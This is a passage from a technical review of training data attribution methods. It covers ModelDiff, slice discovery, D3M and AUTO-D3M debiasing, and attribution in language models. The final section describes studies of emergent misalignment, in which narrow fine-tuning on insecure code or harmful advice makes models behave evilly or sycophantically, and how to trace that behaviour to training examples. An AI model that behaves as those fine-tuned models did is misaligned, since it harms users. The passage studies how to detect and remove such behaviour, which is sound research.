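| Yes | Yes | The model relies on the feature, and this may be causing the errors |
| Yes | No | The model relies on the feature without visible harm on these images |
| No | Yes | The group is harder, its labels are wrong, or the real cause is another feature |
| No | No | The name is wrong, or the direction has no bearing on this kind of error |

Even in the first row, the feature might not cause the errors. For example, photographs with lakes might also be blurrier. Retraining with a different mix of images is the best way to find out, as long as blur doesn't change along with the background.

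### ModelDiff

Shah and colleagues took attribution directions through the first three steps in *ModelDiff*. They wanted to know which features models use under one training procedure but not under another. Their method starts with two datamodels for each target, one per procedure, each scaled to unit length. Call them θ₁ and θ₂. The residual vector is what remains of θ₁ after removing the part that points along θ₂:

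r = θ₁ − (θ₁ᵀθ₂) θ₂.

Suppose there are two training images, and a target has θ₁ = (0.8, 0.6) and θ₂ = (1, 0). The inner product of θ₁ and θ₂ is 0.8, so r = (0.8, 0.6) − (0.8, 0) = (0, 0.6). Both procedures use the first training image for this target, but only procedure 1 uses the second.

PCA on the residual vectors of all the targets gives candidate directions. To check that a direction u really distinguishes the procedures, Shah and colleagues compute the explained-variance gap,

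Δ(u) = ‖Θ₁u‖² − ‖Θ₂u‖²,

where Θ₁ and Θ₂ are the two attribution matrices. Each term is the sum of the targets' squared projections onto u. For the single target above and u = (0, 1), the gap is 0.6² − 0² = 0.36.

As the previous section explained, if the scores add up exactly, shifting each example's chance of inclusion in a random half according to its weight in u changes a target's expected output by half its projection. Squaring these changes, adding them up for each procedure and subtracting the second total from the first gives a quarter of the gap Δ(u). (The paper's proof leaves out the factor of a quarter, but this doesn't affect comparisons between directions.) A large gap therefore means that the first procedure's models are more sensitive to this change in the data. Scaling the rows weakens the link between the gap and sensitivity, because scaled rows no longer predict outputs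 in their original units.

Shah and colleagues then looked at the targets with the largest projections, guessed which feature those targets shared, and edited test images to add it. The table gives the change in the models' average confidence in one class.

| Dataset and procedures | Feature added | Class | Change under one procedure | Change under the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living17, with or without data augmentation | Spider web | Spider | +15% (with) | +1% (without) |
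| Living17, with or without data augmentation | Yellow polka dots | Salamander | +14% (with) | +2% (without) |
| Waterbirds, from scratch or pre-trained on ImageNet | Yellow patch | Landbird | +12% (from scratch) | −4% (pre-trained) |
| Waterbirds, from scratch or pre-trained on ImageNet | Human face | Landbird | +4% (pre-trained) | −1% (from scratch) |
| CIFAR-10, small or large learning rate | Window-like pattern | Truck | +7% (small) | +2% (large) |
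| CIFAR-10, small or large learning rate | Black-and-white patch | Dog | +14% (small) | +9% (large) |

Each figure averages results over all the test images and 500 models per procedure, so chance differences between seeds can't explain much of it. The sizes also depend on the edit, and stronger patterns widened the difference between the procedures. For the spider web, the paper gives 11% and 13% elsewhere.

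Data augmentation here included random cropping, and allowing smaller crops made the models more sensitive to webs and polka dots. This gradual change is further evidence that augmentation is responsible for the web result. The black-and-white patch is weaker evidence of a difference between the procedures, because it affected both kinds of model.

Comparing Waterbirds models trained by two procedures provides a partial control. If a yellow square made any network more likely to predict "landbird", both kinds of model should have responded. But this doesn't establish that the colour matters, since the models trained from scratch might respond to any bright square. Testing patches in other colours would show whether they do.

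The tests show that the model relies on a feature, but not whether that reliance does harm. Yellow birds may well be more likely to be landbirds, in which case using the colour could raise accuracy. To determine whether it does harm, one would need to compare error rates for yellow waterbirds with those for other waterbirds over the same backgrounds.

Neither of the Waterbirds directions is about land and water, the planted bias. This is probably because both procedures rely on backgrounds (worst-group accuracy was 63.9% for the pre-trained models and 5.7% for those trained from scratch), and computing residuals removes much of what the procedures share. ModelDiff is suited to finding what a change in training does to a model, but an audit of one dataset should also include PCA on the ordinary rows.

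### Putting a name to the feature

Every feature in the table started as a person's guess. Shah and colleagues strengthened their guesses by finding the training images that influenced the targets much more under one procedure than under the other. For the landbirds with people in the background, these images contained faces. For the dogs, whose small pictures were hard to interpret, they showed black-and-white objects from other classes.

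The researchers also used CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, to name the directions automatically. From about 20,000 common English words, they picked those whose similarity to the images at the end of a direction most exceeded their similarity to the rest of the dataset. This produced "yellow", "lemon" and "sulphur" for one Waterbirds direction and "florists", "faces" and "counselors" for the other. The words agree with the researchers' own guesses, but the second list might have led someone without those guesses to test for flowers.

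*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* describes a method that marks the influential region within a training image. In one test, a model learned to tell sheep from cows, with a red patch as a spurious feature. For a sheep that the model mistook for a cow, the most influential training image was another sheep, and the method highlighted its red patch. A bright patch is easy to interpret, but a lake covers much of a photograph, and if it were highlighted, the influential feature might be water, the colour blue or an open horizon.

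In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested how often people correctly guess what kind of image a model fails on. They studied slice discovery, the task of automatically finding groups of images, called slices, on which a model does badly. Fifteen computer science students looked at slices from an object-recognition model, 20 images at a time, and described the kind of photograph they thought the model failed on. The researchers then collected images that matched each description and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points lower than on the class as a whole.

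| Source of the images shown | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random misclassified images | 35% |

Of the two slice discovery methods, Domino and PlaneSpot, only Domino had a statistically significant advantage over random errors. Descriptions that fitted more of the images were no more likely to be correct. Of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions based on the two methods. The three students who saw each slice gave the same description for only a quarter of the slices.

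These mistakes happen because a method that looks for errors favors images the model got wrong, so the model's accuracy on the returned images can be much lower than on all images that fit the same description. Suppose a dataset has 100 photographs of trains in snow, and the model misses the train in 20 of them, a rate no higher than for trains in general. The method might return 15 of the misses and five photographs in which the model recognized the train. All of the returned photographs show snow, and the model's accuracy on them is 25%, compared with 80% on all 100 photographs of trains in snow. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) therefore treats slice discovery as a way to generate hypotheses, and tests each one on all the images that fit the description.

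Attribution directions are less prone to this mistake because PCA doesn't select images for being wrong. A similar mistake is still possible, because the targets at the end of a direction may be unusual lake photographs whose error rate doesn't apply to lakes in general. Disagreement between viewers is also likely to be a problem, so it's better to ask several people to name the direction independently and test all the plausible names.

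### Finding slices with image embeddings

Most slice discovery methods represent each test image as an embedding, a list of numbers from a neural network, and look for regions where the model makes many errors. They don't use training data attribution. *Domino* (2022) uses CLIP embeddings, the labels and the model's predictions to fit a mixture model, which divides the images into overlapping clusters. It then finds phrases whose embeddings match each cluster.

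Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, look for a direction instead, as PCA does, but choose it to separate right predictions from wrong ones. Their method has four steps:

1. Record which held-out images of a class the model classifies correctly.
2. Compute each image's CLIP embedding.
3. Train a linear classifier on the embeddings to predict whether the model was right.
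4. Rank the images along the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary.

They tested the method on CelebA faces, using a model trained to tell old from young on a dataset with too many old men and young women. Old women and young men made up 33% of the images examined, but 89% of those the method flagged as likely errors. The classifier's accuracy on new images also tracked the strength of the planted correlation between age and gender, so it gives some indication of how consistent the errors are, and PCA has no equivalent measure.

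CLIP also makes the direction easier to name. The method compares the direction with (c − r)/‖c − r‖, where r is the embedding of a generic caption, such as "a photo of a person", and c is the embedding of a more detailed one. Subtracting r leaves only the added detail. In a test with 20 broad categories of CIFAR-100, a set of small images, the researchers made one kind of object rare in each category. The top caption named the rare kind in 80% of cases.

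Methods like these take little compute because they need only one trained model and its predictions, whereas Shah and colleagues trained at least 50,000 models for each procedure. But they need enough errors to learn from. A standard CIFAR-10 model made so few that Jain, Lawrence and colleagues mainly studied a weaker one. The methods would also reveal little about waterbirds that the model classifies correctly because of a lake in the background. CLIP may also not represent the feature that matters, such as the signature an X-ray scanner leaves in its images.

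The InfEmbed paper comes closest to directly comparing embeddings with attribution. Its method clusters by training-data influence instead of running PCA. Wang and colleagues compared it with Domino on 1,235 models with known faults caused by rare examples, spurious correlations or wrong labels. The table gives the share of the top ten images in a slice that belonged to the true faulty group.

| Data | Method | Rare examples | Spurious correlation | Wrong labels |
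|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images | Domino | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Natural images | InfEmbed | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Medical images | Domino | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Medical images | InfEmbed | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Medical time series | Domino | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Medical time series | InfEmbed | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.81 |

InfEmbed did better in eight of the nine comparisons, but for spurious correlations its lead was only 0.02 to 0.10. On a second benchmark, with artificial images, it found 91% of the known faults and PlaneSpot found 85%. However, 15% of the faults InfEmbed reported were false, compared with 7% for PlaneSpot.

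Wang and colleagues also planted a signal (a tag, stripes or blur) in X-rays to test whether InfEmbed could trace errors to the training images that contained it. They added the signal to every training image of one class and to no others. About 80% of the training images that most harmed performance on the worst slice had the signal, but we can't tell from this whether InfEmbed found the signal or the class.

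More recent work doesn't settle the comparison. *CB-SLICE* (2026) compares its method with Domino and three other slice discovery methods, and *GH-ESD* (2025) compares its method with seven based on embeddings or language. Neither includes InfEmbed or PCA on attribution scores. Both report precision among the top ten images, and *CB-SLICE* matches each known faulty group with the discovered slice that fits it best. Extra slices that correspond to no real fault therefore don't lower its score, although an auditor would have to investigate them.

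A much simpler method, grouping images only by their true and predicted classes, can also work well. In the Domino paper, this baseline did very well when a spurious correlation was strong, and sometimes did better than Domino itself. For Waterbirds, this means looking at the waterbirds that the model classifies as landbirds, which takes a few minutes. An auditor should do this first, then use attribution directions to look for dependences that the errors don't reveal.

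## Removing the training examples behind a group's errors

When a model does badly on waterbirds over land, one can use attribution scores to find the training images that lower its margins on those birds, delete them, and retrain. If accuracy on the group rises, that is evidence that the deleted images contributed to the errors. *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection* (Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a method called D3M (Data Debiasing with Datamodels). D3M needs group labels for a validation set of held-out examples, but not for the much larger training set. A variant called AUTO-D3M infers the groups from the top component of an attribution matrix.

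### How D3M chooses what to remove

1. Compute a TRAK attribution vector for every validation example.
2. Average the vectors within each group g. Entry i of the average, τ(g)ᵢ, estimates how much training example i raises the group's average margin.
3. Train a model in the ordinary way and measure its average loss ℓ_g on each group.
4. Give each training example a group alignment score, which is a weighted average of its scores for the groups:

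   Aᵢ = Σ_g exp(ℓ_g) τ(g)ᵢ / Σ_g exp(ℓ_g).

5. Remove the examples with negative alignment scores.
6. Train a new model on the rest.

Suppose there are two groups, with losses of 0.2 and 1.2. Their weights are 0.27 and 0.73.

| Training example | Score for the low-loss group | Score for the high-loss group | Alignment score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.30 | −0.20 | −0.07 | Remove |
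| B | +0.60 | −0.20 | +0.02 | Keep |

Both examples hurt the high-loss group equally, but B helps the other group enough to make up for it.

The weights depend only on the differences between the losses, and they can be fairly even. Four groups with losses of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 get weights of 0.20, 0.21, 0.25 and 0.34, so D3M would be improving something close to the plain average over groups. Multiplying the losses by a constant β before taking exponentials controls how much the weights favor groups with higher losses. With β = 0 all groups count equally, and with a very large β only the worst one counts, which is a problem if the model does badly on several. Jain and colleagues use β = 1 and don't tune it.

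A more direct approach is to search for the training set with the best predicted margin on its worst group. The project's blog post, *D3M*, explains that this is a linear program if the scores are perfect, but in practice the solution was unstable and very sensitive to errors in the scores. Fixed weights avoid this because each example's score alone decides whether it stays. But the weights come from the original model, and removing examples may change which group does worst.

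Removing every example with a score below zero requires no calibration, since multiplying all the scores by a positive constant doesn't change their signs. But if 10,000 examples have no real effect, random errors will push about half of their scores below zero, and D3M will delete about 5,000 of them unnecessarily. This may be why the rule removed slightly more than the best number of examples on one of the datasets below. The slower alternative is to try removing different numbers of examples, retrain the model for each, and keep the number that gives the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set.

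A higher average margin doesn't guarantee fewer errors either. If a group has two images with margins of 3 and −1, raising the first to 5 doubles the average but leaves the second image misclassified.

The last step has to be retraining the model from scratch. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) tested two alternatives on models that had learned a spurious pattern from a few training examples. The first was to continue training without those examples for 70 epochs, as long as the original training. The second was to use influence functions to estimate the effect of deleting them. On all three datasets, the models still relied on the pattern about as much as before.

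### Implementing the scores

Given an attribution matrix, the selection takes a few lines of Python:

```python
# T: one row per validation example, one column per training example
# group, loss: the group and the loss of each validation example
groups = np.unique(group)
tau = np.stack([T[group == g].mean(axis=0) for g in groups])
l   = np.array([loss[group == g].mean() for g in groups])
w   = np.exp(l) / np.exp(l).sum()
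A   = w @ tau
keep = np.where(A >= 0)[0]
```

The code that Jain and colleagues released runs the whole procedure in one call. Its documented usage requires a group label for every validation example, so it covers D3M but not AUTO-D3M.

Anyone computing the scores independently should use TRAK's own formula, in which the p in the factor 1 − p is the training example's probability. The D3M paper's main text uses the target's probability instead, but its appendix uses the training example's, and so does *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* in its account of TRAK as published. The choice affects which examples D3M removes. With the target's probability, validation images that the model is unsure about dominate their group's average, and training images that it already fits almost perfectly keep their full scores.

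The appendix also puts a minus sign in front of the formula, which contradicts its definition of a score as the output with the example minus the output without it. Anyone who followed that sign would delete the most helpful images and keep the harmful ones. These may only be mistakes in the write-up, but they are a good reason to check a few scores by hand before deleting anything.

### AUTO-D3M

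AUTO-D3M replaces the group labels with groups it derives from the scores. For each class, it takes these steps:

1. Stack the attribution vectors of the class's validation examples.
2. Find the top principal component v.
3. Project every example onto v and split the class in two at a threshold λ.
4. Run D3M with the resulting groups.

Jain and colleagues set λ so that the worse-performing group in each class contains 35% of that class's validation examples. A dataset with two classes therefore has four groups.

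Removing the training examples behind a group's errors relies on the idea from the previous section that, when a model performs poorly on a group, its predictions for that group depend on different training examples than its predictions for the rest of the class. Jain and colleagues call such a group "data-isolated". But a large component isn't necessarily harmful.

The missing detail about centring matters for step 2, because centring can change v, as in the earlier fish example. It does not matter for step 3, because centring would shift all the projections by the same amount and the 35% rule uses only their order.

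### Results on four datasets

Jain and colleagues tested both versions on Waterbirds and three other datasets:

- **CelebA-Blond** is the hair-colour task described earlier. Women appear in 94% of the photographs labelled "blond".
- **CelebA-Age** uses the same celebrity photographs to separate young from old people. The researchers selected training images so that young women and old men outnumber young men and old women by four to one.
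- **MultiNLI** asks whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. Negation words are more common in the contradictions, so a model can use them as a shortcut.

The rival methods require different amounts of information about the groups. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a model, then trains again with extra copies of the examples it got wrong. DFR keeps the features of an ordinary network and fits linear classifiers to a validation set with balanced groups. RWG draws batches with an equal share of every group, while SUBG discards examples at random until the groups are the same size. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

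| Method | Group labels needed | CelebA-Age | CelebA-Blond | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 56.7 | 45.9 | 57.9 | 67.2 |
| AUTO-D3M | None | 76.0 | 83.8 | 81.0 | 75.0 |
| JTT | Validation set | 61.0 | 81.6 | 63.6 | 72.6 |
| DFR | Validation set | 70.4 | 88.4 | 89.0 | 74.7 |
| D3M | Validation set | 75.6 | 90.0 | 87.2 | 76.0 |
| RWG | Both sets | 75.6 | 88.4 | 81.2 | 68.4 |
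| SUBG | Both sets | 68.5 | 88.3 | 85.5 | 67.8 |
| Group DRO | Both sets | 74.8 | 90.6 | 72.5 | 77.7 |

D3M improves on standard training by 9 to 44 percentage points, far more than random variation is likely to explain. It also matches or beats most methods that need group labels for the training set. Differences of about a point mean little because the table has no error bars. AUTO-D3M scores slightly higher than D3M on CelebA-Age despite having less information, and the appendix lists D3M at 75.5% on MultiNLI instead of 76.0%.

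DFR gets the best result on Waterbirds, where training directly on the validation set gives it an unusual advantage. That set contains 133 waterbirds over land, more than twice as many as the training set.

Some of the competing methods may also have scored lower than they could have. For Group DRO on Waterbirds, *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists 91.4%, the published figure that other papers also quote. Jain and colleagues used a small network, ResNet-18, and trained Group DRO for at most 20 epochs with a learning rate ten times lower than D3M's, so it may not have finished learning. Their appendix also gives the same average accuracy over groups (86.51%) for Group DRO and RWG, which could be a copying error. D3M's 15-point lead over Group DRO on Waterbirds is therefore not good evidence that D3M is better.

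On Waterbirds, SUBG cuts each group to 56 images, leaving only 224 of the 4,795 training images, yet its worst-group accuracy is within two points of D3M's. Sorting a few thousand photographs by background is a modest task, while computing D3M's scores required training 100 networks. D3M makes more sense for datasets that are too large to sort, or where discarding so much data would hurt accuracy. It beats SUBG by 7 points on CelebA-Age and 8 points on MultiNLI.

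### The cost in overall accuracy

Jain and colleagues write that their approach can preserve accuracy on ordinary, skewed data, but for the four datasets the appendix gives balanced accuracy, the equally weighted average of the groups' accuracies. D3M raised balanced accuracy from 83.4% to 91.5% on Waterbirds, from 82.6% to 91.1% on CelebA-Blond, from 78.0% to 81.1% on CelebA-Age and from 80.9% to 81.5% on MultiNLI.

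Balanced accuracy can rise while ordinary accuracy falls. Suppose a Waterbirds model gets 98% right in each of the two common groups and 68% in each of the two rare ones, for a balanced accuracy of 83%. After debiasing, it might get 92% and 91%, which raises balanced accuracy to 91.5%. But if 95% of photographs come from the common groups, as in the training set, ordinary accuracy falls from 96.5% to 92.0%. The published Waterbirds results are consistent with a loss of this size or with no loss.

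*FairNet* (Zhou, Liu and Jiang, 2025) contains the only outside comparison with D3M so far, and it reports ordinary accuracy. It lists D3M as using no group labels, which corresponds to AUTO-D3M. All figures are percentages.

| Method | CelebA, overall | CelebA, worst group | MultiNLI, overall | MultiNLI, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 95.8 | 77.9 | 82.6 | 67.3 |
| D3M without group labels | 95.2 | 82.0 | 81.0 | 72.8 |
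| FairNet without group labels | 95.8 | 82.3 | 82.5 | 73.1 |
| Group DRO | 94.0 | 87.4 | 80.8 | 78.2 |

So there was a small downside here (0.6 and 1.6 points). FairNet leaves the training data unchanged and adds a correction to the network that switches on for inputs likely to come from a minority group. Its 0.3-point lead over D3M in worst-group accuracy is too small to mean much.

These results are consistent with the original paper's finding that the method helps without group labels, but they aren't a replication, because Zhou and colleagues used different networks and their CelebA task was to predict whether a person is male, with blond hair as the incidental feature. As of October 2026, no other team seems to have published a dedicated replication of D3M.

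### Which examples D3M removes

To find out how many examples need to be removed, Jain and colleagues removed CelebA-Age training images in order of alignment score, starting with the most negative. Worst-group accuracy peaked after about 10,000 removals. Balancing the dataset would mean removing 30,000, because the larger groups have 40,000 images and the smaller ones have 10,000.

This result is the paper's best evidence that scoring individual examples adds something beyond counting the examples in each group. Even if all 10,000 removed images came from the larger groups, those groups would still outnumber the smaller ones by three to one, yet the model did better than one trained on balanced groups. Removing images at random, from the whole set or only from the larger groups, was also less efficient than removing them by score.

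Ten thousand images are a fifth of the training set, although the paper calls them a small number of examples. Removing that many could make the model worse on groups that nobody measured, such as people with glasses. Choosing a smaller training set to save computation raises similar concerns. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analyses how this selection affects bias in the data and in the resulting models.

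CelebA also labels features such as hair colour and eyebrows, so the researchers could average the alignment scores over smaller subpopulations. Young people with grey hair had particularly negative averages, as did old people with stubble or bushy eyebrows. The averages for the two older groups make sense because stubble and bushy eyebrows are more typical of men, and these images strengthen the link between being old and being male.

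Jain and colleagues looked at random images from the worst subpopulations and found that many had labelling errors, such as platinum blond hair marked as grey. But that example is an error in the hair annotation, which the age classifier never used in training. An image of a young woman with platinum hair and the label "young" is a correctly labelled training example, so removing it doesn't correct a labelling error. To show that D3M finds wrong labels, someone would have to check the age labels of the removed images and compare their error rate with that of random images from the same groups, which the paper does not report.

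They also retrained the model without five whole subpopulations: young people with grey or blond hair, and old people with stubble, bushy eyebrows or sideburns. Worst-group accuracy rose from 56.7% to 68.4%, about three fifths of D3M's improvement. This result is easier to examine than D3M's because anyone can read the list and object to it. A control that removed equally many young women and old men without these features would make it more convincing. The improvement is almost the same as SUBG's, and having fewer images from the larger groups might account for much of it.

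### Debiasing ImageNet classes

Researchers already knew about the biases in the four benchmarks. ImageNet has no official groups, so Jain and colleagues used it to test whether the method could find and repair unknown biases. They held out 10% of the training set, computed TRAK scores for seven classes, and looked at the images at each end of the first component. They then named the feature that seemed to separate the two ends, such as whether there was a person with the fish.

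Jain and colleagues repaired each class with D3M, sorting the validation images by the named feature, and separately with AUTO-D3M, using the automatic split. Their preprint gives detailed results for four of the classes, again in percent.

| Class | Feature | Worst group, standard training | Worst group, AUTO-D3M | Worst group, D3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red wolf | Coat colour | 22.6 | 39.3 | 52.4 |
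| Tench | Person present | 78.1 | 80.0 | 86.9 |
| Cauliflower | Cooked or not | 63.6 | 79.4 | 79.6 |
| Strawberry | On a plate or not | 35.6 | 50.5 | 51.9 |

The automatic split achieved nearly all of D3M's improvement for cauliflowers and strawberries, about half for red wolves, and a fifth for tenches.

Each class has only 50 test images, which the researchers sorted into groups by hand. In a group of 25, one image changes the accuracy by 4 percentage points, and an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 10 points. The 1.9-point improvement for tenches is equivalent to less than one image. The improvements for the other three classes are too large to dismiss this way, but their sizes are very uncertain.

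Accuracy over all 1,000 classes was 64.0% with standard training and fell by 0 to 0.27 points after the removals. The largest drop equals about 135 of the 50,000 test images. The repaired class improved, so the drop came from other classes, though it may only reflect random variation between runs. A real drop is plausible because the training images that lowered accuracy on red wolves may well show similar animals and help the model recognise those.

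### How far AUTO-D3M avoids group labels

AUTO-D3M doesn't use group labels, and Jain and colleagues didn't use any to tune the retraining, but some knowledge of the groups still entered the experiments.

The clearest case is MultiNLI, where the researchers picked the negation component by inspection. The paper doesn't report how well the first component works, so the 75.0% measures how well the method works when the person using it already knows what to look for.

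The fixed share of 35% can also dilute a small struggling group. Suppose a class has 200 validation examples, of which ten struggle, with an average loss of 1.2, while the others average 0.2. The automatic group will contain 70 examples. Even if it includes all ten struggling examples, they make up only a seventh of the group, and its average loss is 0.34. Its weight relative to the rest of the class is then 0.54, compared with 0.73 for the ten alone, and its average attribution vector mostly reflects examples that aren't struggling. Jain and colleagues give no reason for choosing 35% and no results for other shares.

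The Waterbirds validation set also helps, because it has far more waterbirds over land than a random sample of the training set would, and groups with few examples produce weak components. An auditor with an unfamiliar dataset usually has only held-out data with the same imbalance as the training data.

To measure the effect on ImageNet, people had to name the features and sort the test images. But the groups came from the same directions that AUTO-D3M used for the repair, so the results show improvement on the splits the method proposed and don't measure its effect on groups it missed. These splits also match weaknesses that earlier papers had reported, which makes the directions more credible but doesn't show how the method would do on a class where nobody has found a problem.

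The paper doesn't report how often the automatic groups agree with the real ones, which would be useful to know, though they may not have to agree closely. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) tested two debiasing methods, Group DRO and resampling, on four datasets, dividing each into groups in many different ways. Some divisions improved worst-group accuracy and others lowered it. That 2025 study also reports that the best way to improve fairness for one set of groups is sometimes to debias with a different set, and that a performance gap between groups is not a sufficient reason to use them. An automatic split with a clear difference in error rates could therefore still be a bad basis for deleting data.

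The only limitation Jain and colleagues state is the need for group annotations, which they mention in the conference's required checklist. They discuss TRAK's compute requirements in a short note on scalability. TRAK needs one gradient computation per training and validation example for each of 100 models. They don't examine how the fixed 35% or errors in the scores affect the results. They also don't report linear datamodeling scores, so we don't know how accurate the TRAK scores were on these datasets.

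An auditor can reduce these problems by running AUTO-D3M with several components and several shares. If someone can sort even 50 validation images per class by the suspected feature, the results will show which automatic split, if any, is worth acting on.

### Other ways to repair the training

Worst-group accuracy can also be improved without attribution. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) describes a method that looks for images from the rare groups by measuring how much a trained model's predictions change when the image is perturbed. It then gives the images it flags more weight in a second training run. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, an improvement almost the same as AUTO-D3M's. The method flagged about twice as many images as the rare groups contain, but accuracy on the common groups fell by only one or two points. The paper tests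 one dataset with one random seed, so the match with AUTO-D3M may be a coincidence. The method is still a useful baseline to try before training 100 networks.

GSR, the method in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, is closer to D3M but changes the weights of training examples instead of deleting them. It works in two stages:

1. Train a network on part of the training data, without group labels.
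2. Freeze everything except the last layer. Retrain that layer on the remaining data, use influence functions to shift weight towards the examples that most reduce the loss of struggling groups in a small labelled set, and repeat.

GSR retrains a regularised last layer, a problem with a single best solution, so the influence function gives the exact rate at which the loss changes with each training example's weight. It also updates each group's importance in every round, while D3M sets it once at the start. On average, GSR's worst-group accuracy was 1.0 percentage point higher than that of the best earlier method with the same number of group labels.

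Reweighting works less well when the whole network can change, because a large network that fits every training example tends to reach much the same solution whatever the weights. Deleting an example avoids this problem because the network no longer trains on it. D3M retrains every layer, but GSR cannot change the features that the network learned in its first stage. If those features barely capture a bird's shape, no choice of weights for the last layer will recover it.

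*Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025) applies attribution to stages of training instead of individual examples. The researchers divided the training of a CelebA hair-colour classifier into ten stages and estimated how much each contributed to the model's performance, to find when the link between blond hair and gender arose. This could help when a bias comes from a particular stage, but correcting the dataset still requires finding the examples responsible.

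## Attribution and behaviour directions in language models

Researchers who trace a language model's behaviour to its training data can rarely retrain as often as those who study small image classifiers. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models from scratch on different datasets, but their academic budget limited them to models of at most 760 million parameters. To work with larger models, researchers usually study fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts an existing model. Many also use LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of added ones. Retraining is then affordable, but it tests only the effects of the fine-tuning data, not those of the far larger body of text the model learned from in pretraining.

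A language model's output is also harder to reduce to one number, because the model makes a prediction for every token of its response. Khaddaj and colleagues describe a version of TRAK that averages the margin over tokens:

f = (1/T) Σⱼ log(pⱼ/(1−pⱼ)),

where T is the length of the text and pⱼ is the probability the model gives to the correct token at position j. (The paper prints the formula without the logarithm, which its own loss formula requires.) An average can hide the token that matters. If a training example raises the margin of the first word of a 100-token response by 5, and that word decides whether the model refuses, the average rises by only 0.05.

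The third difficulty is that a behaviour such as flattery can take many forms, so tracing a single response, with its one topic and wording, can mislead. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) asked a model fine-tuned on extreme opinions how to get revenge. It recommended a weapon and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech law. An ordinary influence function ranked training texts about legal terms, tax relief and dining near the top. These texts may have influenced the wording, as in the mT5 fact-tracing experiment, but removing them is unlikely to make the model less violent.

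### Directions among examples and directions inside the model

One way to address this difficulty is to trace a direction inside the model instead of a response. This kind of direction is different from the principal components of an attribution matrix.

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Many behaviours correspond roughly to a direction in the space of these lists. A simple way to find one is to average the activations over responses that show the behaviour and subtract the average over responses that don't. A linear probe is a direction fitted to labelled examples to detect a chosen property. A sparse autoencoder learns thousands of directions without labels, and only a few of these directions are active on any given text.

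| | Attribution direction | Activation direction |
|---|---|---|
| It has one weight for each | Training example | Number in a layer's activations |
| Two responses score alike if | They depend on the same training examples | The model represents them alike |
| To test it | Change the training data and retrain | Change the activations of the trained model |

Two responses can have similar activations even if the model learned them from different texts. An activation direction for flattery therefore shows how the model represents flattery but doesn't identify the texts it learned to flatter from.

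### Concept Influence

Concept Influence, the method Kowal and colleagues propose, starts from an activation direction v and estimates how each training example affects the model's activation along it. Let a(x) be the activations at one layer on a text x, and let f_v(x) = vᵀa(x). The score of a training example z is

score(z) = −∇f_v(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

This is an ordinary influence function with f_v in place of the target's margin, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. The paper omits the minus sign from the formula, so implementing it as printed would rank the examples that most strengthen the trait last. The score still depends on the text x, for which the researchers used the fine-tuned model's most extreme responses, but v determines which aspect of those responses counts.

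The method takes as long as an ordinary influence function, so Kowal and colleagues also derive two shortcuts:

1. Replace the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix.
2. Ignore how the parameters of the earlier layers affect the activations. The score becomes −vᵀ∇L(z), with the gradient now taken with respect to the activations.
3. Replace the negative gradient with the activations on the training response minus those on the response the model would have given before fine-tuning. This is Projection Difference, a method from earlier work on persona vectors (activation directions for character traits).
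4. Drop the model's own response, which leaves vᵀa(z). This is Vector Filter.

In an invented example, two training responses have these activations along a direction for "evil":

| Training response | Its activation | Activation of the model's own response | Projection Difference | Vector Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Vector Filter ranks B first, although the model already answers that prompt in the same way and has little to learn from it.

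The derivation explains why the shortcuts might agree with Concept Influence, but it doesn't bound the error, so experiments are needed to show whether the shortcuts work. The first step alone is drastic, since TRAK lost most of its accuracy on CIFAR-2 without the inverse matrix.

Kowal and colleagues tested all the methods on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. They used four datasets: extreme opinions, insecure code, dangerous medical advice and wrong solutions to school maths problems. Half of each dataset was harmless. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA, ranked the training examples, removed the highest or lowest ranked, and fine-tuned again. A separate language model then rated the fine-tuned models' responses for evil or sycophancy from 0 to 100. The directions they traced in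 these tests were persona vectors.

Concept Influence gave the best results for evil in the Qwen model on all four datasets. It also beat ordinary influence functions in every other setting, according to the main text, though the abstract describes the two as comparable. The shortcuts did well when the training data resembled the test questions, and Projection Difference was the best method for sycophancy on the opinions and medical datasets. Vector Filter sometimes failed completely on the maths mistakes. A few examples also had a large effect. Fine-tuning on all the insecure code gave an evil score of about 1, while fine-tuning on a subset chosen by influence gave a score about ten times higher.

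The shortcuts are much faster than Concept Influence. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with Vector Filter, 142 with Projection Difference and 1,170 with Concept Influence, excluding the time to approximate the Hessian.

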